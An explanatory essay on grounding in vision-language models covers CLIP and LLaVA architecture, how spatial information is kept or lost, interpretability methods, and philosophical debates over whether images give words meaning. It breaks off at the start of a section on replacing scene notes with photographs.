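# Grounded language in vision-language models: what the models represent and where their grounding fails

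## What grounding means and how vision-language models are built

Vision-language models are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, or a score of how well an image and a text match. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and find buttons on a computer screen. Suppose someone shows such a model a photograph of a breakfast table and asks where the cup is. The model correctly answers, "The cup is left of the plate," but it may have made little use of the photograph. Most of these models start from a language model that learned from a vast amount of text before it received any image, and some statements about cups and plates are more common in text than others. The answer may come from the photograph, from patterns in text or from both, and its wording is the same in every case. Xiwei Liu, Yulong Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Grounding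 Isn't Knowing* that the coarse layout of a scene may be enough to answer a spatial question correctly, without a precise location for either object.

A simple check is to mirror the photograph and ask again. If the answer does not change from "left" to "right", the model did not base it on the picture. Many experiments on these models are more careful versions of this check. Researchers usually call the property they test for "grounding", but the word has several meanings.

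### Three uses of "grounding"

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" for the tie between a word and the thing, property or relation it stands for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) calls this referential grounding: "Paris" refers to a city, and so does a map of Paris. Relational grounding, by contrast, ties a word to other words, as "bachelor" to "unmarried", and a model can learn a great deal of it from text alone. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) uses the word "pasticciotto" to illustrate what text may leave out. A newcomer to Italian who looks it up finds more words, while a picture of the pastry lets them connect the word with something seen. The worry about symbols that lead only to other symbols goes back to a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In the breakfast sentence, "cup" and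 "plate" need to be tied to objects and "left of" to a relation, which also depends on whose left the speaker means.

In computer vision, "visual grounding" usually means localization, or finding the region of an image that a phrase describes. This meaning is narrower and easier to score. Given "the cup", the model returns a box, a mask over the object's pixels or a point. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes two common ways to express a box. Some models write its coordinates as ordinary digits, and others round them to the cells of a grid and use a special token for each cell.

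Researchers who study dialogue use "grounding" in another sense. For Clark and Brennan (1991), it is the work two speakers do to make what one of them has said part of their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that NLP researchers apply the word to almost any link between text and data, and they urge the field to adopt the richer sense used in dialogue research. Most systems do what they call static grounding, in which the system looks up an answer in a source that both sides assume is correct. Dynamic grounding involves an exchange, such as "Which cup?" followed by "The blue one." Such exchanges can fail unnoticed. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes conversations about maps in which two people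 seem to agree but mean different places, particularly when one map shows more copies of a landmark than the other.

From here on, "grounding" means the connection between a word and what it stands for, and "localization" means finding the image region that a word or phrase describes. Localization is one possible sign of grounding, because a model that can draw a box around the cup has connected the word "cup" with part of the image. But the box and the sentence are separate outputs, and a model that is good at producing one may not be good at producing the other. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite follow-up work that found no causal link between training on localization and a drop in hallucinated objects, which are objects a model mentions that aren't in the image.

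### Contrastive models

Vision-language models have two main designs. The simpler one scores how well an image and a text match, and doesn't generate sentences. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector. A linear projection maps each vector into a shared space. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two projected vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

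Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs from the web. The program computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, which gives N real pairs and N² − N wrong ones. It then adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score higher and the wrong ones lower. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and caption j, and $\tau$ for a temperature that the model also learns. The loss for choosing captions is

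$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image i out of all N. A second, symmetric loss measures how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and training lowers the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

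They had first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognize the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption, in any order. Replacing the baseline's prediction task with the contrastive loss made learning another four times as efficient.

A drawback of contrastive training is that it may give a model little reason to learn a phrase like "left of". The loss is already low once the right caption scores higher than the others in its batch. If no other caption there mentions a cup and a plate, the model can match the caption to its image from those two nouns alone. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott relays this hypothesis from an early study of spatial captions in his article *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*. To test whether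 CLIP can tell which side of the plate the cup is on, a researcher has to write out both "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate" and compare their scores. An encoder that ignores prepositions will give them nearly the same score.

### Generative models

A generative model writes the answer itself. Haotian Liu, Chunyuan Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an influential one, LLaVA, largely out of existing parts. They took the image encoder from CLIP and a text-only chat model, Vicuna, as the language model backbone, the network that predicts text. Between them they put a projector, at first a single matrix W. If the encoder turns an image into a set of vectors Z, the projector computes

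$$H = W \cdot Z$$

where each vector in H has the same length as the vectors that stand for words in Vicuna. These are the visual tokens. The backbone has no separate channel for vision: as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) puts it, the visual tokens serve as additional prefix tokens, placed where earlier words would otherwise stand.

LLaVA-1.5, the version in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a small two-layer network as its projector instead of the matrix. It takes in the breakfast photograph at 336 by 336 pixels, and its encoder cuts the image into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. The encoder lines the patches up row by row, so the patch in row r and column c, counting from zero, gets the sequence number 24r + c. If the middle of the cup is in row 12, column 5, and the middle of the plate is in row 12, column 14, their patches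 are numbers 293 and 302. The patches then exchange information through attention, an operation in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. As a result, the encoder's output vector at position 293 describes a piece of the cup in its surroundings. The projector turns the 576 vectors into 576 visual tokens.

After them come the tokens of the question, "Where is the cup?" The backbone processes the whole sequence, layer by layer, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It adds one token to the sequence and repeats the procedure. Once the answer has reached "The cup is", the words "left" and "right" compete for the next place. The probability of an answer with L tokens is the product of these steps:

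$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image},\text{question})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid\text{image},\text{question},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training raises this probability for the reference answers. Every factor depends on the image, the question and the words already written, and nothing in the formula favors the image. Where the text alone predicts the next word well, the model can lower its loss without using the image. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite several studies that trace hallucination to this reliance on text and find that the image's influence fades as the answer gets longer.

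Haotian Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the projector, using 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they adjusted both the projector and the backbone, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. A text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and lists of box coordinates, without access to the images.

The design of encoder, projector and backbone is still in use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a model with a newer encoder and a projector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The first training stage changes only the projector, and then all three parts train together, on more than two trillion tokens in total. The model also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone, which gives the backbone finer detail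 than the encoder's last layer alone would. Its successor, Qwen3.5, keeps a separate vision encoder, according to the configurations in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). A few models have no separate encoder. Fuyu, for example, feeds image patches almost directly into the language model, and Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report that it did clearly worse than models of similar size. Companies disclose much less about their strongest commercial models, so research on internals relies on open models, and Trott cautions against assuming that the findings apply to commercial ones.

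### How position enters and how it can get lost

Turning a photograph into a sequence of tokens reduces its two dimensions to one. In LLaVA-1.5's sequence, the patch to the right of a given patch is one step away, while the patch below it is 24 steps away. The last patch of one row is next to the first patch of the following row, although the two are at opposite edges of the picture. Some signal has to preserve the grid for "left of" to have any basis in the image.

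With absolute position embeddings, the encoder learns a vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the patch vector at that place before the first layer. LLaVA-1.5's encoder works this way. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* plotted its position vectors and found that they fell into distinct rows and columns, even though the model stores them as a plain list. Rotary position embeddings act on attention instead of changing the patch vectors. Attention computes how much weight one patch gives another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. The rotary method first rotates both vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so the result depends on the distance and direction between the two patches. The two-dimensional version, which Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses, reserves part of each vector for horizontal position and part for vertical position. For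 the cup and the plate, the displacement is nine columns and no rows.

The backbone then applies its own position code. In LLaVA, this is the token's number in the sequence. The Qwen models give every token three numbers, for time, height and width. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that word tokens have the same value in all three, so the scheme is equivalent to an ordinary one-dimensional code for text.

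Information about position can be lost at several points along this route. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) discusses an extreme case in the encoder, an image of a single uniform color. If the encoder adds position vectors, even identical patches produce different visual tokens. If it uses only rotary embeddings, each patch averages copies of the same vector, which gives that vector again whatever the weights are, so the backbone receives the same token many times. Photographs are rarely so uniform, but the case shows that added position vectors become part of the tokens, while rotary embeddings only influence how the tokens mix.

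The projector can also lose spatial information. LLaVA-1.5 keeps all 576 image tokens, whereas InstructBLIP condenses an image into 32 (*Visual Funnel*, 2025). Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report criticism that such compressors produce something like a bag of words, which records what is in the image but little about where it is.

Even a signal that reaches the backbone may have no effect there. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens before passing them to the backbone. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 58.6 percent on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and by less than one point on three other benchmarks. They also retrained the model with fewer visual tokens, and even a single averaged token in place of 576 lowered scores by no more than 8.5 points on any benchmark they tried. They conclude that the model treats an image largely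 as an unordered bag of tokens, but grant that the benchmarks may not require position; a model can answer "Is there a dog in the picture?" without knowing where the dog is.

Another problem with the shuffling test is that it moves the tokens after the encoder has added its position vectors, so token 293 can still carry information about its original place at row 12, column 5. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that this matters. It used pictures of colored squares and replaced their tokens with ones that kept the colors but held no information about order. The backbone still rebuilt some of the order in its middle layers, but when the encoder's position signal was present, that signal dominated. A model that relies mainly on position information inside the tokens should lose little performance when they are shuffled, so the small drops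 that Qi and colleagues measured do not show that this information is missing.

Qi and colleagues propose that the cause is the size of the vectors. Visual tokens entered the backbone with lengths between about 10 and 1,000, and word tokens with lengths between 0.3 and 1. They argue that long vectors produce large attention scores, and that the backbone learns to damp these scores, which also shrinks the position signal. One step in this explanation is doubtful, because backbones of Vicuna's type rescale every vector before they compute attention scores. Still, spatial accuracy improved when the visual tokens were scaled down to the size of word tokens, so size seems to matter, whatever the mechanism.

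### Tools for measuring grounding

Some tools need only the model's output. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, which is lower when the model predicts the word better. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 without the photograph and 0.8 with it, the surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits. The size of this drop measures how much the photograph helped the model predict that word.

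Other studies examine the model's internal vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off those vectors. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* trained probes at every layer of the backbone to recover each visual token's row and column. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and, without any training, applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vectors into word probabilities, as if the network stopped there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the accuracy of spatial answers read this way was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97 percent at the end. A tuned lens first passes the vector through a small correction that researchers train for each layer, since middle layers may encode information in a different format. It might rank "left" as the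 most likely word at a layer where the logit lens returns only noise.

Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from some positions in the input to others. Trott describes a study that gave models an image and a caption that contradicted each other. Some heads strengthened whichever of the two the models were asked about.

Causal interventions change a model's internal vectors or components and measure how its answer changes. In one such experiment for *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, an average vector took the place of the visual tokens that covered one of two objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 percent, while its accuracy at naming the relation between the two objects fell only from 96.1 to 94.8. Attention knockout, a second technique, blocks some positions from drawing on others, for instance the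 words of the question from drawing on the cup's tokens. Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another. The experimenters ran a model on a photograph with an object and on a copy with the object painted out, and then moved the output of single heads from the first run into the second. With L as the surprisal of the correct answer, the share of the lost information that a head restores is

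$$\frac{L_{\text{painted out}}-L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{painted out}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

A value near 1 means that this head alone brings back most of what the missing object took away.

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Probes could recover positions from the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet the model chose the right spatial relation from four options 24.8 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Interventions come closer to showing use, but they can also mislead. Some heads made the answer worse when experimenters patched them in alone, which suggests that those heads do harm. But removing them from the network did not consistently help, and accuracy tended to decline.

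## Arguments about whether images can give words their meaning

Mirroring a photograph shows whether the picture influences a model's answer, but not whether that influence gives the word "left" a meaning. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what gives words meaning. Some think that words need a connection to perception, while others think that text can be enough. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the NLP researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Because of this disagreement, an experimental result that counts as evidence of grounding on one account may be irrelevant on another.

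### Learning from a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no language. A footnote extends the point from the dictionary to the whole of Chinese literature, which is similar to the text a modern language model learns from.

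The argument opposed the view, then dominant in cognitive science, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. A symbol system combines symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for things, but the rules would work just as well if nobody did. The meaning therefore comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. Thoughts have meaning without an outside reader, so thinking must involve more than manipulating symbols.

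Harnad proposed building meaning up from perception. An "iconic representation" copies the shape that an object casts on the retina, and lets a system tell two horses apart. A "categorical representation" keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things that might be confused with them, and the name "horse" is attached to this representation. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, "zebra" can be grounded by defining it as a horse with stripes, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognize one from the description. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the categorical features from images paired with feedback about their names. CLIP's training on captioned photographs closely resembles this.

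Images are only part of Harnad's proposal. He writes that an icon does not mean its object, just as the image in a camera does not, and that "horse" is only a response to horses until names combine into propositions. He also rejects building a complete symbol system first and attaching a camera to it later. LLaVA somewhat resembles that plan because it started with a language model already trained on text, although later training on images changed the language model too.

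Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding, their term for a tie between words and sensory representations, only connects one representation to another. If the vector for the word "cup" needs something to connect it with cups, so does the vector for the image of a cup. Harnad's 1990 paper already contains an answer, which is that the link from the cup to its image is causal and needs no interpreter. But a causal link is not enough for meaning. Smoke carries information about fire without meaning fire, and it cannot misrepresent anything. For Harnad, meaning also depends on what the whole system can do. If the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, their interpretation no longer depends on an outsider. The disagreement is then about whether such abilities are enough, or whether a system must also have acquired them in the right way.

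### The octopus and the photographs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the dictionary worry to language models. They call any observable realization of language "form", for example marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across. To understand e is to recover i. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. "The cup is left of the plate" has the same standing meaning at every breakfast, but one speaker may use it to offer coffee and another to complain about how someone set the table. Their argument has three premises:

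1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Data that contain only forms do not carry enough signal to learn that relation.

It follows that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. To support the third premise, Bender and Koller describe two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only produce something like earlier replies to similar messages. When she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

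This has not held up as a prediction about conversation. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But later models often give plausible answers to such requests, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus would still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however much text it had read. That is true, but nobody can show objects to a text-only model, so it would fail this test whether or not its words had meaning.

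Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is more useful for vision-language models. In it, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data never paired words with images, and say that this is their point. Captioned photographs do provide that pairing, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. The octopus argument as it stands therefore does not apply to vision-language models.

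Images are not form under Bender and Koller's definition, since a photograph of a cup is not a piece of language. A critic might still call them form because the network receives images as vectors and learns which of them go with which words, much as a text model learns which words go together. Suppose the octopus had a second cable that carried photographs of whatever the castaways were discussing. It could learn which photographs go with "coconut" and so pick out the referent from several alternatives, which Bender and Koller said it could not do. If these signals still count as mere form, it is hard to see why the signals in a human optic nerve do not, and the argument would then deny meaning to people as well.

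Photographs are less informative about intent, since a picture of the breakfast table seldom shows why anyone mentioned the cup. Bender and Koller cite research in which toddlers learned labels from a person attending to the same object, but not from a speaker behind a screen. They also mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German. Television pairs speech with pictures, so such pairing may not be enough for a child to learn a language. But the original study mentioned the Dutch children only in passing. A network that sees as many captioned images as CLIP did also may not need the help a child does.

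### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes, without showing, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one. Even for concrete words, the referents do not seem to fix the meaning. People picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, yet they can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or pheromone stamps used by intelligent ants, none of which they considered when learning the word. All of these stamps play the same role, since someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

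If that is right, we can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or architecture, and researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn many of these relations from text, because people used their concepts to write it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result by Packard and colleagues, which showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of its behavior. Such results are a good reason to distrust intuitions about what text leaves out, but they are not evidence that text contains enough information.

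Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. In this account, images only enrich meanings that text has already begun to supply. The octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, just as many people have not known that water is H₂O, but they still have the rest of the concept.

Different worlds can fit the same network of relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would pick out the network that belongs to ours. For example, people in a mirror image of our world might use "left" for the side that we call right. They would write the same books, with the same relations among the words, so a learner who had only the books could not tell which of the two worlds they described. The learner could tell from one photograph of a cup and a plate with a caption saying which is on the left.

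Piantadosi and Hill have a partial answer, since they never claimed that reference plays no role. They cite work in which text-only models needed only a few examples to match their color words to real colors, which suggests that the models had already learned the right relations. One example is also enough in the mirror case, but no amount of text can supply it. Learning which side is "left" and which is "right" therefore requires images or some other contact with the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explores a middle position, in which reference could arise because people's practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations among words.

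The same difficulty affects a popular kind of evidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that a linear map from a vision model's vectors into a language model's input is often enough to produce accurate captions. LLaVA's first projector was a map of this kind. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues that this success does not establish that the words already referred to what the images show, because geometric resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The mirror world supports the claim that resemblance is not sufficient, since its structure matches ours perfectly and the words still refer to opposite sides.

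### Reference through a history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words may refer to things even if the model has never perceived anything. They start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes their main example, in which Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. She has had no contact with him, and the only thing she believes about him is false. Her word still refers to Peano, which is why her belief is false of him. The text that trains a language model comes from the same kind of community, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history its words share with Lucy's may be enough for the model's words to refer.

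*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that Lucy has more than a word's history to rely on. For Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker borrows a word's referent by intending to use the word as others have used it, and a model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection and respond by considering what kind of intention could plausibly be required. If it had to be an explicit thought about earlier speakers, young children might not meet the requirement. If a settled tendency to follow the community's usage is enough, a model trained to continue human text might well have it. Images make no difference to this dispute, because Lucy does not need a portrait of Peano to refer to him, and giving a model one would not supply the missing intention.

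The causal account of reference is most convincing for names. Someone who constantly confuses left and right still uses the English words, and her directions are wrong because "left" still means left when she says it. Yet most people would hesitate to say that she has fully grasped the word. A causal history may determine what a word refers to without giving the speaker the ability to apply it correctly. Most experiments on vision-language models measure that ability.

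### Why images may be neither necessary nor sufficient

Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on history, but theirs is the history of the model's own training, so their account doesn't need intentions. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. It must carry information about that thing, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets if selection or learning preserved it because it carried the information. They explain functions with the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because that is why hearts still exist. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Unlike smoke, these neurons can be in error, as they are when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

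They think that a text-only model can meet both conditions. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model learns from the same testimony. As for function, developers tune chat models to favor answers that people judge accurate. This tuning strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model could therefore refer to things without receiving any images.

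Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are not enough to give words their meaning. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "cup" with the look of a cup, its sound on a saucer and the movement of lifting it, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But it would learn as a text model does, by predicting the next item in a record of other people's experience. They conclude that richer input alone would not give the network's states the function of representing the world.

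The 2023 version of the paper goes further and concludes that CLIP lacks referential grounding, because contrastive training gives it no function that involves the world. This is hard to reconcile with what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about the board game Othello. A network trained only to predict moves in the game forms an internal record of the board, and they think it plausible that it thereby acquires the function of predicting legal moves. CLIP seems to be in a similar position, since it has to find the right caption among thousands. A state that responds to cups helps it do this, because photographs of cups tend to have captions that mention cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière might answer that such a state tracks only pixels. In their later reflections, they say that a model with image input "still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space". But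 they accept that edge-detecting neurons represent edges, even though these neurons respond to patterns of light.

The case against CLIP is therefore weak, but the general point still holds that images help only where training rewards a model for using what they show. Whether it does can differ from word to word. A contrastive model that can match captions by their nouns alone could have referential grounding for "cup" and none for "left of". LLaVA's second stage of training is more promising, because its reference answers drew on captions and box coordinates, so success depended partly on where objects were in the image. Coelho Mollo and Millière now find the most interesting cases in robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and actions together. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully.

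Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but considers the problem unsolved. In a comment on the later reflections, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more causal complexity changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a weaker claim than the one Stegemann disputes. They say that a state can represent something even in a system that understands nothing, and they think of edge-detecting neurons the same way.

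### What each position predicts

These positions lead to different experiments, and they read the same result differently.

| Position | Would count for grounding | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | The model has seen horses and stripes but no zebras, and recognizes a zebra from a description | It cannot tell apart or identify the things it names |
| Bender and Koller | After training on paired images and text, it finds what new sentences describe in new photographs | Its answers ignore changes in the photograph |
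| Piantadosi and Hill | Its internal states relate to each other as human concepts do | It accepts "the cup is left of the plate" but not "the plate is right of the cup" |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training preserved a state because it tracks the cup's position, and the answer depends on that state | No state carries the position, or the model makes no use of it |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its words come from a community that used them to refer | Its words have no such history |

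Only the first of these positions uses behavior to settle the question. Harnad's standard is the full range of human abilities with objects, including handling them, so a model that passed every test with photographs would meet only part of it. Even a system that met it fully might not have meaning in the subjective sense.

For Bender and Koller, behavior can count for or against a model trained on paired images. Their claim about text-only models is much harder to test, because they can attribute such a model's success to shortcuts in the data or to a partial reflection of meaning in form. Piantadosi and Hill's view is also hard to test through behavior, because it can accommodate failures. If a model fails the mirror test, they can say that its concept of "left" lacks one component but keeps the others. Their view is easier to test by comparing the relations among a network's internal states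 with those among human concepts. Ellie Pavlick, whose position *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes, likewise argues that studies of a model's representations should settle the question.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, no behavioral test could settle whether a model's states are grounded, because grounding depends on how the model came about. If an accident produced an exact copy of a trained network, the copy would give the same answers to every mirrored photograph, but its states would represent nothing because no selection would have given them a function. Wrong answers wouldn't settle the matter either, since a state can have the function of tracking the cup's position and perform it badly. An experimenter would need to find the state, change it to see whether the answer changes, and follow it through training to learn why it persisted.

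On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the mirror test has no bearing on whether a model's words refer. A model that answered "left" to both photographs would be wrong about one of them, and it could be wrong only if the word already referred to the left.

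## Training experiments that follow how words become tied to what they name

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's internal state refers to cups only if training preserved that state because it tracks cups. To check this, an experimenter has to observe the training. A finished model such as LLaVA-1.5 is poorly suited to this because its language backbone and image encoder had both learned about cups before they were connected. Several groups have instead trained small models from scratch, or withheld particular words from them, to study how a word becomes tied to its referent.

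### Two tokens for every word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained models on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts also include notes on what was happening, such as the child taking a book from the mother. Each word in the experiment had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The model received the two tokens for "book" as arbitrary numbers, with no more in common than the numbers for "book" and "giraffe". The models started with random weights and learned only to predict the next token, so any link between the two tokens had to come from the training text.

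The test used 100 nouns that children learn early, each in ten short contexts that never occurred in training. In one of them, the scene is "The child asked for a new book" and the child then says "I love this". A model that has learned the link should give the speech token for "book" a higher probability here than after "The child asked for a new toy". Write $s$ for surprisal, $c_n(u)$ for context n with the object u in the scene, and $v$ for the word under test. The grounding information gain of the word is

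$$G(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{u\neq v}\Big[s\big(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c_n(u_{\text{scene}})\big)-s\big(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c_n(v_{\text{scene}})\big)\Big]$$

with N = 10 contexts and M = 99 wrong objects. Suppose that a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after the matching scene and 0.05 after the scene with the toy (the numbers are invented). With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 1.61 and 3.00 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The gain for this pair is the difference, ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the object in the scene made no difference to the prediction, the gain would be zero.

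The gain rose during training in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that processes a sequence by updating a running state. Surprisal leveled off early at a high value after the wrong object but kept falling after the right one. The gain therefore grew mainly because the models got better at using the right object, not because wrong objects misled them more.

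LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed hardly any gain. Wu and colleagues say this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running state and cannot look up an earlier token by its content. Mamba-2 also has a running state, so compression alone can't be the reason, and the experiment does not isolate which difference between the two designs matters.

A model might show a positive gain only because it has memorized which tokens tend to appear together. To test this, Wu and colleagues cut the training text into chunks of 512 tokens and counted the chunks that contained both tokens of a word. At each stage of training, they measured how well the logarithm of this count predicted the word's gain. In Transformers and Mamba-2, the share of the variation in gain that the count explained (R²) rose sharply early on and then fell, while the gain kept rising. In the LSTM, R² kept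 rising but the gain barely changed. The researchers conclude that the successful models rely on simple co-occurrence at first and on richer features later.

The falling R² shows only that a word's gain doesn't simply keep pace with how often its two tokens have appeared together. R² is computed across words, so it also falls when rare words catch up with common ones. Suppose the two tokens for "giraffe" appear together in 100 chunks and those for "book" in 2,000, and a model needs 50 such chunks to learn a word. Early in training, the counts will predict which word the model has learned better. Once it has learned both, they won't, even if it learned them from co-occurrence alone.

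### Heads that carry the object to the word

To locate the link inside a 12-layer Transformer, Wu and colleagues computed the saliency of each attention weight, which is the weight multiplied by how sensitive the prediction error is to it. They followed the route from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word, where the model makes its prediction. Saliency on this route was weak at first and later peaked in layers 7 to 9. The tuned lens showed a similar pattern, with the surprisal of the correct word beginning to drop markedly at layer 7 at 10,000 training steps.

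Some heads in the network resembled two types named in earlier research on language models, gather heads and aggregate heads. A gather head collects information from earlier tokens into the object's token, so the scene token for "book" might come to include the information that the child asked for it. An aggregate head moves information from the object's token to the position where the next word is predicted. In the example, it moves information to the position of "this", which makes "book" more likely to come next. A head counted as one type or the other if at least 30 percent of its saliency ran along the corresponding route. At 20,000 steps, there were on average about six gather heads per context, mostly around layers 3 and 4, and about seven aggregate heads, mostly around layers 7 and 8.

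The experimenters then set the output of these heads to zero. Without the aggregate heads, surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so the typical probability of the correct word fell by more than half. Removing the same number of random heads from each layer left surprisal at 4.76. Removing the gather heads did not raise it either (4.69). Wu and colleagues suggest that the test sentences were so simple that the object's own token was enough.

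Selecting heads by saliency, which measures their influence on the prediction, does not by itself explain why removing the aggregate heads hurts the model. The gather heads were also selected by saliency, and the model did as well without them. The timing fits too, since at 500 steps there were almost no aggregate heads and removing them changed nothing. It is still unclear how specific the damage is, because the results are reported as surprisal and not as the gain, so they do not separate a loss of the link from a more general loss in predicting nouns.

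The link makes the right word much more likely, but an average surprisal of 4.77 is still high. It corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 120, which is low partly because a sentence that begins "I love this" can end in many ways.

### Replacing the notes with photographs

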